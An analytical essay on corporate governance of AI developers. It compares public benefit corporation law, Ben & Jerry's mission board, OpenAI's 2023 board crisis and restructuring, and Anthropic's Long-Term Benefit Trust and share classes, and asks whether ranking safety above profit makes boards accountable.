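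Nevada makes repealing the duty to balance harder than an ordinary change to a company's articles. Owners of at least two-thirds of every class of shares must agree, including classes that normally have no vote. This protects minority investors who care about the mission, but a small group of like-minded owners can easily reach two-thirds, and nobody outside the company has a say. Delaware has become more lenient. Its 2017 code had a section on special votes for certain amendments and mergers of PBCs, but the present code does not, so the ordinary rules for changing a charter apply. Shareholders who no longer want the board to be bound by the duty can release it by repealing the duty.

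### What boards negotiated for other people

American law has given many boards a similar freedom for much longer. The state takeover laws of the 1980s included constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider workers, customers, suppliers and communities when deciding whether to sell a company. More than thirty states have had such a statute. Unions supported the statutes because they feared layoffs.

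Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined what directors did with this freedom. They studied all 110 deals they could find from 2000 to 2019 in which a private equity firm bought a public company for at least $50 million in a state with such a statute. Private equity firms buy companies to raise their financial returns, and they often cut jobs, so a board that cared about its workers had good reason to ask for protection for them.

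The boards were able to bargain. Talks with the buyer typically lasted about six months, and in 78% of the deals the price rose during the talks. The table lists some of what the sellers obtained.

| Who benefited | What they obtained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Premium over the earlier share price | 25% (median) |
| Executives, as a team | Payment for their own shares | $13.1 million (median) |
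| Executives, as a team | Severance and other payments linked to their jobs | $8.1 million (median) |
| Chief executive | Firm promise of a job after the sale | 27% of deals |
| Workers | Limits on layoffs | 3% of deals |
| Workers who kept their jobs | Pay protected for a time, usually a year | 68% of deals |
| Communities | Pledge to keep the headquarters in place | 8% of deals |
| Customers | Any protection | 1 deal |
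| Suppliers, creditors, the environment | Any protection | None |

Even the few promises to workers and communities were weak. Pay protection covered only workers the buyer chose to keep, and some agreements explicitly let the buyer dismiss anyone at any time. In 94% of the deals, the contract barred outsiders, including workers, from enforcing any promise that would benefit them. Section 365(b) similarly keeps the beneficiaries of a PBC from enforcing the board's duty to balance.

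Bebchuk and colleagues consider several explanations and settle on incentives. Suppose a buyer will pay $1 billion for a company without conditions, or $980 million if it must promise not to lay off workers for two years. Executives who own 2% of the shares would lose $400,000 by insisting on the promise and gain nothing measurable. Shareholders' power to reject the sale might also have deterred boards from asking for such promises, though with a median premium of 25%, many boards could have accepted a slightly lower price and still offered shareholders an attractive deal.

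The study did not compare these sales with sales in states without such statutes, but it didn't need to, because a law cannot have produced protections that hardly exist. A more serious gap is that it covers only completed sales. Some boards may have used their freedom to refuse a buyer who would have harmed workers. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that such a board would usually do better to sell with protections attached, so protections should appear in the data. This is persuasive where a contract can protect workers adequately. But a board that did not trust a buyer to keep its promises might still refuse to sell, and the study could not detect that.

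Other research suggests that the statutes did have some effect. In *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* (2016), Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk found that companies obtained more patents, and more frequently cited ones, after their states adopted constituency statutes. They suggest that the statutes encouraged experimentation and made employees more inventive. If they are right, allowing boards to consider other interests can do some good even if no one forces them to.

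The two findings are compatible. A board that treats its engineers better to get more patents can also satisfy shareholders, because patents are easy to count and may earn money. A promise not to lay people off after a sale costs money to shareholders who are about to leave. AI developers might similarly use their freedom for safety research that improves their products, and still neglect precautions that benefit only outsiders.

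### What companies did after a public promise

In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, their association, promising to "deliver value" to all their stakeholders. Commentators treated it as a historic break with shareholder primacy. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) collected more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies among the signatories and looked for changes in the two years after the statement.

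They found very few. Most of the companies that updated their governance guidelines reaffirmed shareholder primacy. Shareholders at 26 companies proposed ways of putting the statement into practice, and all 26 companies opposed the proposals. Most explained that signing had not required them to change anything. In the documents they sent to shareholders the following year, 109 of the 128 companies did not mention the statement unless a shareholder proposal forced them to. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *'Stakeholder' Talk Proves Empty Again*, also recall their earlier finding that the chief executives signed without their boards' approval.

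The companies also kept paying their directors in ways that tied them to the share price. The guidelines of 70 companies required or recommended that directors own shares or receive part of their pay in shares, generally to align their interests with shareholders'. Although the companies had announced several goals, none tied directors' pay to any measure of how workers, customers or communities fared.

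Martin Lipton, a lawyer who advises large companies, called the study's method "a farce", according to Curation's *Do corporations care?*. He objected that formal documents may not reflect what happens inside a company, and pointed to JPMorgan's commitments to minority communities and Nike's work on circular supply chains. The objection is fair, since a company can raise wages without rewriting its bylaws. But a few favourable examples cannot show that the statement caused them, or that the companies did more than was good for business. The study is better evidence of what the companies thought they had promised than of how they treated people, because when shareholders asked them what the promise required, most replied that it required no change.

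### When permission is enough

Defenders of the PBC can accept all this and still value the form, because the statute may protect directors who want to balance interests even if it cannot compel those who don't. In an ordinary Delaware company, as Cook explains, directors may consider other people's interests only as a means of benefiting shareholders. PBC directors "can and must balance" those interests, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026)'s summary of the ruling.

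The difference is greatest when someone wants to buy the company. Suppose one bidder offers $500 billion for an AI company and plans to dismiss its safety staff, while another offers $480 billion and will keep them. Directors of an ordinary company who had decided to sell would find it hard to justify taking the lower bid. Directors of a PBC could take it to protect the company's mission, provided they were informed and had no conflict of interest.

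The protection matters much less in daily business, because the business judgment rule would already protect an ordinary company's directors if they delayed a model's release to run more tests.

However, this permission does not make directors accountable, because it protects the opposite choice equally well. Directors who took the $500 billion and let the buyer dismiss the safety staff would satisfy section 365(b) as easily as those who refused, because both boards would have considered the interests and struck a balance. No one harmed by the decision could challenge it, and a shareholder who challenged it would have to show that no sensible person would accept an extra $20 billion.

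Permission to balance profit and safety can be enough when directors already want to protect the public and the main thing stopping them is fear of shareholder lawsuits. Dodd had such directors in mind. It also helps if whoever appoints the directors shares their aims, since directors who are protected from lawsuits can still be voted out.

The companies in the studies by Bebchuk and colleagues and by Bebchuk and Tallarita mostly lacked those conditions. Their shareholders elected the directors, who usually owned shares themselves, and the law's permission changed neither fact. The same permission could matter much more at OpenAI and Anthropic if the mission guardians choose directors willing to use it.

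## Directors chosen to guard a mission: Ben and Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic

Founders who doubt that shareholders will elect directors willing to put a mission ahead of profit can have someone else choose the directors. Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, made such an arrangement when Unilever bought it in 2000, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since made their own. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, know of no other company where people not chosen by investors can override them to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with their interests. These arrangements have already drawn opposite criticisms, that the mission guardians will do too little and that they will do too much.

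### Too little or too much

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that guardians will do too little. Hart and Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe how a well-behaved company can be taken over by a bidder who cares only about money. The chapter argues that AI companies guarded themselves against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders, but they depend on scarce engineers and on large technology companies that supply money and computing power. Both groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", hold big stakes in future profits.

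Superstakeholders can influence a board without a vote because they can leave. Suppose a board delays a model for six months of extra tests and the company's value falls by a tenth. An engineer with $5 million in shares loses $500,000, and a rival offers to cover the loss if the engineer joins. The company can survive disappointed investors selling their shares, but it may not survive losing fifty engineers who know how to train its models. If they take that knowledge to a less careful rival, the delay may not make anyone safer. Guardians who foresee this will hesitate to order the tests.

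Fried and Reiter agree that this may happen, but they also fear the reverse. Investors cannot replace the guardians, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards them for success, because benefiting humanity is too open-ended a goal. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". Guardians with that much freedom may pursue their own view of the mission at great expense to investors, and so clumsily that the mission suffers too. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble". They accept that guardians who cost investors money while advancing the mission are doing their job.

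### Ben & Jerry's from 2000 to 2025

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben and Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and tried to combine profit with social causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, a large consumer-goods company, bought it in 2000. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to share power over its new subsidiary.

Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finances and operations. An 11-seat board would protect Ben and Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block any use of the trademark that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever filled two of the seats. The other nine directors elected one another and their successors. Only a majority of those nine could remove one of them, so Unilever could not dismiss them even though it owned every share.

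Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The directors say that in 2008 they stopped Unilever from closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, a closure they thought would devastate the local economy.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Israeli law made it hard to do this, because a company that sells in one part of the country may not refuse to sell in another. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added a promise to stay in Israel "through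 a different arrangement". The independent directors told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to run out, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent ownership of everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, although the directors had wanted to end those sales.

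The directors sued Unilever the following month. In a December 2022 settlement, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. By November 2024 the directors were back in court, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. That December, Ben & Jerry's ousted Mittal as chair and set term limits for its board. Most of the independent directors have since left.

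Fried and Reiter argue persuasively that the directors defeated their own purpose on sales in Israel, although the almond contract and the Waterbury plant should be weighed too. The harm to investors is harder to establish. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results, and the news story that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributed it to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned, but the Reuters headline they cite mentions a "GSK debacle" and an activist investor, not the Ben and Jerry's dispute. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

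The directors' mandate was also narrower than they thought. The company's articles described its mission as "progressive" but also "nonpartisan", and its listed priorities were matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and growth hormones in milk. Fried and Reiter conclude that the boycott fell outside that mandate. If they are right, part of the problem was that nobody could quickly hold the directors to it, and an arbitrator able to rule within weeks might have stopped the dispute in 2021. The division of powers made the dispute worse, because the directors could announce a boycott but Unilever controlled the business and, through the chief executive, everyone who would have had to carry it out.

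### OpenAI from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI ended up with directors who guard a mission almost by accident. It began as a nonprofit with no shareholders, so its directors' duty was to its charitable purpose. In 2019, when it needed more money than donors would give, it created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors and grant it to employees. The nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, stayed in charge of the whole group.

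OpenAI capped its investors' profits at up to a hundred times what they put in, so a $10 million stake could earn at most $1 billion. It also gave them no licences for artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. One subsidiary's partnership agreement gave the charitable purpose priority over profit, and OpenAI's website advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". These terms ranked the mission above profit much more plainly than the PBC statute does. But usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce its directors' duties, so the public had no more standing to sue than a PBC's beneficiaries have.

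On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. About 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI earlier that year. Altman returned four days after the firing. All but one of the original directors left, and most of their replacements came from senior posts in government and the technology industry. Fried and Reiter add that some of the researchers best known for caring about safety, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies.

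Accounts differ on why the directors acted. Fried and Reiter think they did so "apparently in part" for safety reasons. One former director later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. But Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, prompted the decision.

The two explanations partly overlap. Directors learn about a model's dangers mainly from the people who run the company, so they cannot oversee safety if they doubt what the chief executive tells them. Still, the review's finding makes this case weaker evidence that guardians do too much. Any company's board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, and an ordinary board might have faced the same revolt. On that reading, the guardians failed at a routine duty of directors rather than sacrificing investors to a mission.

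Supporters of either criticism can cite the episode. Fried and Reiter stress that the directors nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and may well have made the company less safe. But the investors kept their stakes, and nobody has measured whether OpenAI's models became more dangerous. A researcher who leaves may also continue the same safety work elsewhere. The evidence for the other criticism is more direct. Employees and an investor that was also a supplier forced directors with full legal authority to reverse their decision within days.

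*Amoral Drift* attributes that pressure largely to equity. This is plausible because a collapse would have made the employees' shares nearly worthless. But the 91% of staff who signed the letter could have had other motives, such as loyalty to Altman, fear for their jobs or reluctance to stand out by refusing. If employees with little equity signed as readily as those with a lot, paying staff in cash instead of equity would not have saved the board.

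### What two failures can establish

Fried and Reiter distinguish guardians whom investors cannot remove, as at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, from those whom a large majority of investors can dismiss, which they believed was the arrangement at Anthropic. The first arrangement broke down publicly at both companies. Fried and Reiter infer that guardians who cannot be removed are risky for investors, and predict that few companies will choose them in future. They do not claim that the arrangement always fails, or that OpenAI would serve society better without it.

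Two failures out of two are fairly strong evidence that breakdowns are not rare, but two cases are too few to tell whether the risk is one half or close to certainty. If half of all such companies eventually broke down, two chosen at random would both do so 25% of the time. If only one in five did, the chance would be 4%.

The calculation also ignores how long each structure lasted. Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before it broke down and OpenAI's about four. That is two breakdowns in 25 years, or roughly 8% a year, though an accurate estimate might be several times higher or lower. At 8% a year, a company would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through its first five years without a breakdown. An investor might reasonably accept that risk for a share in a fast-growing AI company.

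There is also no comparison group. Ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives badly and stumble into boycotts, so an investor needs to know how much more often guardians do so. Guardians' successes are harder to count than their failures. If directors quietly persuade a chief executive to run two more months of tests, and this prevents an accident, outsiders will probably never hear of it. Fried and Reiter's source for the Waterbury plant is a complaint the directors filed in court after relations had collapsed.

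In both breakdowns, investors could not remove the guardians, and the board overestimated what its legal powers would let it do. The directors of Ben & Jerry's did not control the business they wanted to withdraw, and OpenAI's could not make its employees stay. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. Before acting, guardians could establish who would have to cooperate with a decision and how those people could defeat it, which is a different remedy from making guardians easier to dismiss.

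Few other companies with unusual owners are similar enough to add to the sample. A trust that supports a school controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation that funds research and humanitarian work controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Higher profits give both owners more money for their charitable work, so their interests largely match those of other shareholders. Fried and Reiter exclude them for that reason. Bosch and Patagonia also have owners with a mission, but no outside investors for those owners to override. The good financial results of Danish foundation-owned companies are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a mission requires a company to give up revenue.

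OpenAI is partly like Hershey because its Foundation, unlike Anthropic's trust, owns a large stake in the company and can give away more money if the shares rise. That stake makes the Foundation less likely to ruin investors but more likely to be lenient about the safety of a profitable model.

According to research reported in *Amoral Drift*, foundation-owned companies seem to resist profit-seeking better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers, and they do well when those directors see themselves as "virtual owners". OpenAI's present structure looks weak on the first point, since many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Stokel-Walker names two who have no vote on it. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, is only an observer on the company's.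 The chapter expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, will come to feel like owners.

### The case for Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors who will use the freedom that the PBC statute gives them. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who advised the company, present the trust as a refinement of the PBC form in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

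The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets its trustees elect directors. In the original design, they would elect one of the five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Because the transfer was gradual, investors could see how the trustees behaved before losing control of the board. The trustees choose directors but do not run the company, so they are less likely than the Ben & Jerry's board to announce a policy that managers refuse to carry out.

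Anthropic adds that most of its daily decisions involve no conflict between commercial success and the public benefit, and that it does not expect the trust to intervene in them. Its safety research needs advanced models, and revenue helps pay for them. On this view, the trust could be worth having even if it overruled investors only once, provided the danger was serious. But outsiders cannot tell whether trustees who have not intervened are waiting for the right moment or will never act.

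Morley, Berger and Simmerman also describe who can enforce the trustees' duties. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries, such as children for whom a parent has set money aside, can sue a trustee who misuses the money. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which exists to advance an aim and has no beneficiaries, so its founding agreement has to name somebody who can enforce it. According to the three lawyers, the agreement allows suits by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a minimum share of the equity for a minimum period.

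*Amoral Drift* finds this curious in a body meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. Shareholders might sue trustees whose caution damages the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allow the release of an unsafe but profitable model. The right to sue therefore addresses Fried and Reiter's worry much better than the worry that trustees will do too little for safety.

### Who can overrule the trust

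Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic less likely than OpenAI to suffer a breakdown because of what they call a "kill switch". As they described it in May 2026, a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They acknowledged that the switch would also weaken the trust's ability to protect the public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, argued that stockholders might never need to use such a power, because the threat alone could stop trustees from opposing them.

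Shareholders' power to override the trust was hard to inspect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter shortly before its public offering, found no clause granting it. The charter allowed the trust's shares to become ordinary ones, but only with the trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

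The October 2026 prospectus describes a different balance of power. Anthropic now has five classes of shares, three of which exist only to give their holders votes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | At most 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |
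| T | The trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, including for the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

The trust controls four of the board's seven seats, and the founders normally control the other three. According to Anthropic (2026), public investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, including the underwriters' extra shares, for a total of about $93.5 billion. These shares give them no power to choose a director unless most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F votes. In that case, Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

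Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that employees would receive shares with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the trust has moved from investors generally to Anthropic's founders and employees. Public shareholders could not outvote the founders on any general matter, so they cannot count on the kill switch in the way Fried and Reiter described.

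As a result, outside investors have lost much of their protection against trustees who do too much, and they must rely on the founders and employees to defend the share price. The trustees have less to fear from outside investors, but they have to worry about the founders and employees, the groups that *Amoral Drift* describes as most dangerous to a mission. At OpenAI in 2023, a chief executive and his employees defeated the board without any formal power to do so. At Anthropic, the chief executive is one of seven founders who, with the employees, would have that formal power.

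The founders and employees may care more about safety than the shareholders they displaced. The founders created the trust, and by Mowshowitz's account they need the employees' support to override it. The trust's directors would therefore risk losing their seats only if both groups opposed them. If the founders wanted to release a model that the staff considered dangerous, the directors could block it without that risk.

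Both groups have a financial reason to oppose them. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them about $4 billion. A founder could give away as much as 98% and keep a say over the Class F vote, and would still have about $400 million in shares. The pledges make the founders less dependent on the share price, but they would still have a financial interest in it.

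The balance will shift again when founders leave. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, while the trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but says it looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Its four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The prospectus lists AI safety among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have.

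### What the trust's directors can do

A majority of Anthropic's board could dismiss its chief executive, the strongest sanction directors have. The trustees have less direct influence. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's account of the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a planned release was dangerous, they could advise the board and, as a last resort, replace the four directors they had chosen.

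It is also unclear whether a decision to release a dangerous model would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required managers to defer to the board. The charter in force before the offering required the company to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But that rule concerns who has the model, and a model can also be dangerous when ordinary customers use it.

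The trust had also left some of its power unused. Jay Kreps, one of its appointees to the board, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. So for about five months the trust lacked the board majority it had the right to choose, without any formal override.

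Frazier calls choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. This may preserve the founders' original aims, but it could also produce trustees who are reluctant to oppose the founders. An independent selection committee might reduce that risk, but someone would have to choose its members.

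### Who can remove whom, and for what

The next table compares the formal powers in each company. The last column shows who could defeat the guardians in practice or by a formal vote.

| Company | Who chooses and removes the guardians | Whom the guardians can remove | Who can defeat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2025 | The independent directors themselves | One another, but not the chief executive | Unilever, through its control of the business |
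| OpenAI, 2019 to 2023 | The nonprofit's directors themselves | The chief executive | Employees and Microsoft, by leaving or threatening to |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The Foundation's directors themselves | Every director of the company | Employees and investors, by similar threats |
| Anthropic since its public offering | The trustees themselves | Four of the seven directors | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

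None of these companies lets the people its products might harm remove the directors or trustees who guard its mission. Unilever fought the Ben & Jerry's directors because they were costing it money, and it would have had no reason to fight them if they had neglected the social mission. Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trustees for any reason, but they are more likely to agree to do so when the trust threatens the company's growth than when it fails to restrain the company. Stockholders who can sue the trustees have a similar bias.

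OpenAI has an outside check that Anthropic lacks. Because the Foundation is a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee it, and they attached safety conditions to the 2025 restructuring. They can act against directors who do too little to guard the mission, and they don't lose money by doing so. But they may lack the expertise or political will to act, and the conditions can change. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI, finding that its structure made a public offering difficult, asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

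## Whether ranking safety above profit restores accountability

If boards escape judgement because nobody has said which goal comes first, ranking the goals should make boards more accountable. OpenAI offers a partial test. One of the conditions that Delaware and California set for its restructuring requires directors to put the mission first when they decide about safety and security, but they may balance it against profit in everything else.

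### What OpenAI agreed to

Under the charter of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, directors who face a safety or security issue "must solely consider the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. Fried and Reiter point out that the charter also frees directors and officers from any liability for following this rule or helping others to follow it. A shareholder who lost money because the board delayed a dangerous model would therefore be unlikely to win in court. The exemption does not protect anyone who lets profit influence a safety decision.

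This ranking is narrower than the one it replaced. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the change, compares three arrangements. From 2019 to 2025, the mission came before profit in every decision. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have removed that priority entirely. The final version keeps it only for decisions about safety and security. The old rule was simpler to apply because nobody had to work out whether a decision was about safety before knowing which goal came first.

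The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) counts everything that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does as a safety and security issue, and gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does in this area. The committee can demand precautions, and it can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter.

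Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured much the same terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She said the resulting structure "requires primacy for safety and security".

In decisions about safety, the clause puts the mission of benefiting humanity first, which is not quite the same as ranking safety above profit. Without considering shareholders at all, a director could conclude that a model with a small risk of disaster should be released this month because it would help doctors treat thousands of patients. Fortune (2026) quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, who expects it to be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. He has a point, but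 under the clause directors can no longer defend a risky release by saying that shareholders needed the money.

Anthropic's directors have no comparable ranking. According to charter documents that Willison (2026) found, the company's stated public benefit up to 2024 was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The word "responsibly" suggests caution but doesn't specify how much revenue to give up for it. Anthropic relies on its trust to choose directors who will strike a good balance, whereas OpenAI also limits what its directors may consider.

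### Two rules for the same four plans

The four release plans discussed earlier show how a ranking can limit a board's choice. Plan A scores 10 for revenue and 2 for safety, B scores 7 and 6, C scores 3 and 9, and D scores 6 and 5. A board with no announced weights could defend A, B or C. If safety has strict priority, the board must choose the safest plan, C, and can consider revenue only to break a tie. If the board must instead choose the plan with the most revenue among those that score at least, say, 6 for safety, it must choose B.

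Under either rule, an overseer who can see the scores can tell at once whether the board obeyed. A board that chose A could not defend its choice by claiming to give revenue 60% of the weight, because the rule does not let it choose weights. The overseer can check this even if they dislike the rule. Shareholders who think C gives up too much revenue can campaign for a different rule, and the argument will then be about the rule rather than the directors' motives.

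A minimum of 2 or less allows A, one above 2 and up to 6 leads to B, one above 6 and up to 9 leads to C, and one above 9 forbids every plan. Whoever sets the minimum therefore has considerable power, but has to use it before the board chooses.

OpenAI's clause is closer to strict priority because it excludes profit from safety decisions. But it does not determine which plan the directors must choose. They might believe that the revenue score partly reflects how many people a model helps, and so could choose B, or even A, because they thought it best for humanity.

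### A ranking without a measure

Both rules become harder to check if each safety score may be off by 2 points either way. The table shows which plans a board could then defend.

| Rule | If the scores are exact | If safety may be off by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No announced ranking | A, B or C | Any of the four |
| Safest plan first | C | B or C, and D only in a tie |
| Safety of at least 6, then most revenue | B | B, C or D |

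C's true safety score might be 7 and B's might be 8, so a board told to put safety first could defend choosing B. Under the minimum safety score, B might fail because its true score might be 4. D would then be the right choice if its true score were 6 or more, and C would be right if D failed too. The ranking still helps because both rules exclude A, the plan that a board chasing revenue would want most, since A's true safety score cannot be above 4.

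An overseer can restore a definite answer by specifying who bears the burden of proof. If the board may release only a plan that certainly reaches 6, the measured score must be at least 8, and only C qualifies. If the board may release any plan that has not certainly failed, a measured score of 4 is enough, and the board will choose B. Two boards with the same minimum and the same evidence could therefore release different models. OpenAI's clause does not assign the burden. The committee may demand more proof than the company's thresholds require, but the published terms do not oblige it to.

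Even with the burden settled, the overseer can confirm only that the measured score was high enough. If the tests miss a danger, the board can obey the rule and still release an unsafe model. Because everyone knows the minimum score, the people who run the tests will also feel pressure to find an extra tenth of a point when a launch depends on raising a plan's score from 5.9 to 6.

### Too strict or too narrow

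Giving safety strict priority can require absurd sacrifices. Suppose the company finds a fifth plan that scores 9.1 for safety and nothing for revenue. The board would have to choose it over C, giving up all 3 points of revenue for a tenth of a point of safety, a difference far smaller than the error in the scores. A board that applied the rule consistently would have to avoid tiny risks no matter how much profit it lost, and might never release anything.

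A minimum safety score avoids this problem, but safety above the minimum doesn't affect the choice. A plan scoring 6.9 for revenue and 9 for safety would lose to B, which scores 7 and 6, although almost anyone would prefer the new plan. A board could fix this by excluding every plan below the minimum and then choosing the one with the highest weighted average, using weights it had announced. With equal weights, the new plan would score 7.95 and B 6.5. The board would need to choose weights again, but a bad choice would do less damage because the minimum would already have excluded the most dangerous plans.

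Directors who find strict priority for safety too restrictive can also avoid it by deciding that a matter does not concern safety. The stricter the rule, the more they gain by doing so. If OpenAI's board had to divide computing power between a new product and monitoring its models, it could treat the choice as a safety question and ignore profit, or as an ordinary budget decision and balance safety against profit.

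Fried and Reiter, who are concerned for investors, expect many AI projects to raise safety issues, which would leave directors free, or even obliged, to ignore profit much of the time. Not For Private Gain raises the opposite concern, that the clause does not explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying, in which the company's commercial interests may conflict with its mission.

The wording supports either reading. The memorandum settles the question for anything the committee does, but managers and directors will decide many things that never reach the committee. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) observed that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". OpenAI had also not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the board thought it was following the ranking or balancing safety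 against profit.

A promise in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's certificate of incorporation, has a similar weakness. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. This ranks cooperation above winning, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it would recognise such a project. Not For Private Gain noted in 2025 that the promise would bind the company legally only if the certificate of incorporation included it.

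### Nine people on two boards

The Foundation's job is to supervise the company, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board. They must serve the mission in their Foundation role, but on the company's board they must balance it against profit on everything except safety. The Foundation's strongest sanction is its power to dismiss the company's directors. That power has little effect unless those nine people are willing to judge themselves, because the other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, cannot outvote them.

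OpenAI says, in a passage Fried and Reiter quote, that the overlap in directors avoids "fragmented governance". It also says that under its structure its "mission and commercial success advance together". Directors who attend the company's meetings do know more about its models than a separate board would, and a Foundation that knew little could not use its veto well. But a ranking matters only when the mission and commercial success conflict, and directors who expect the two to advance together may not notice when they have to choose.

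The directors also have financial reasons to favour growth. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that, with so many people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation holds a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take average growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the safety committee towards speed.

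The same group counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market in early September 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but leaves the company's board to decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgement.

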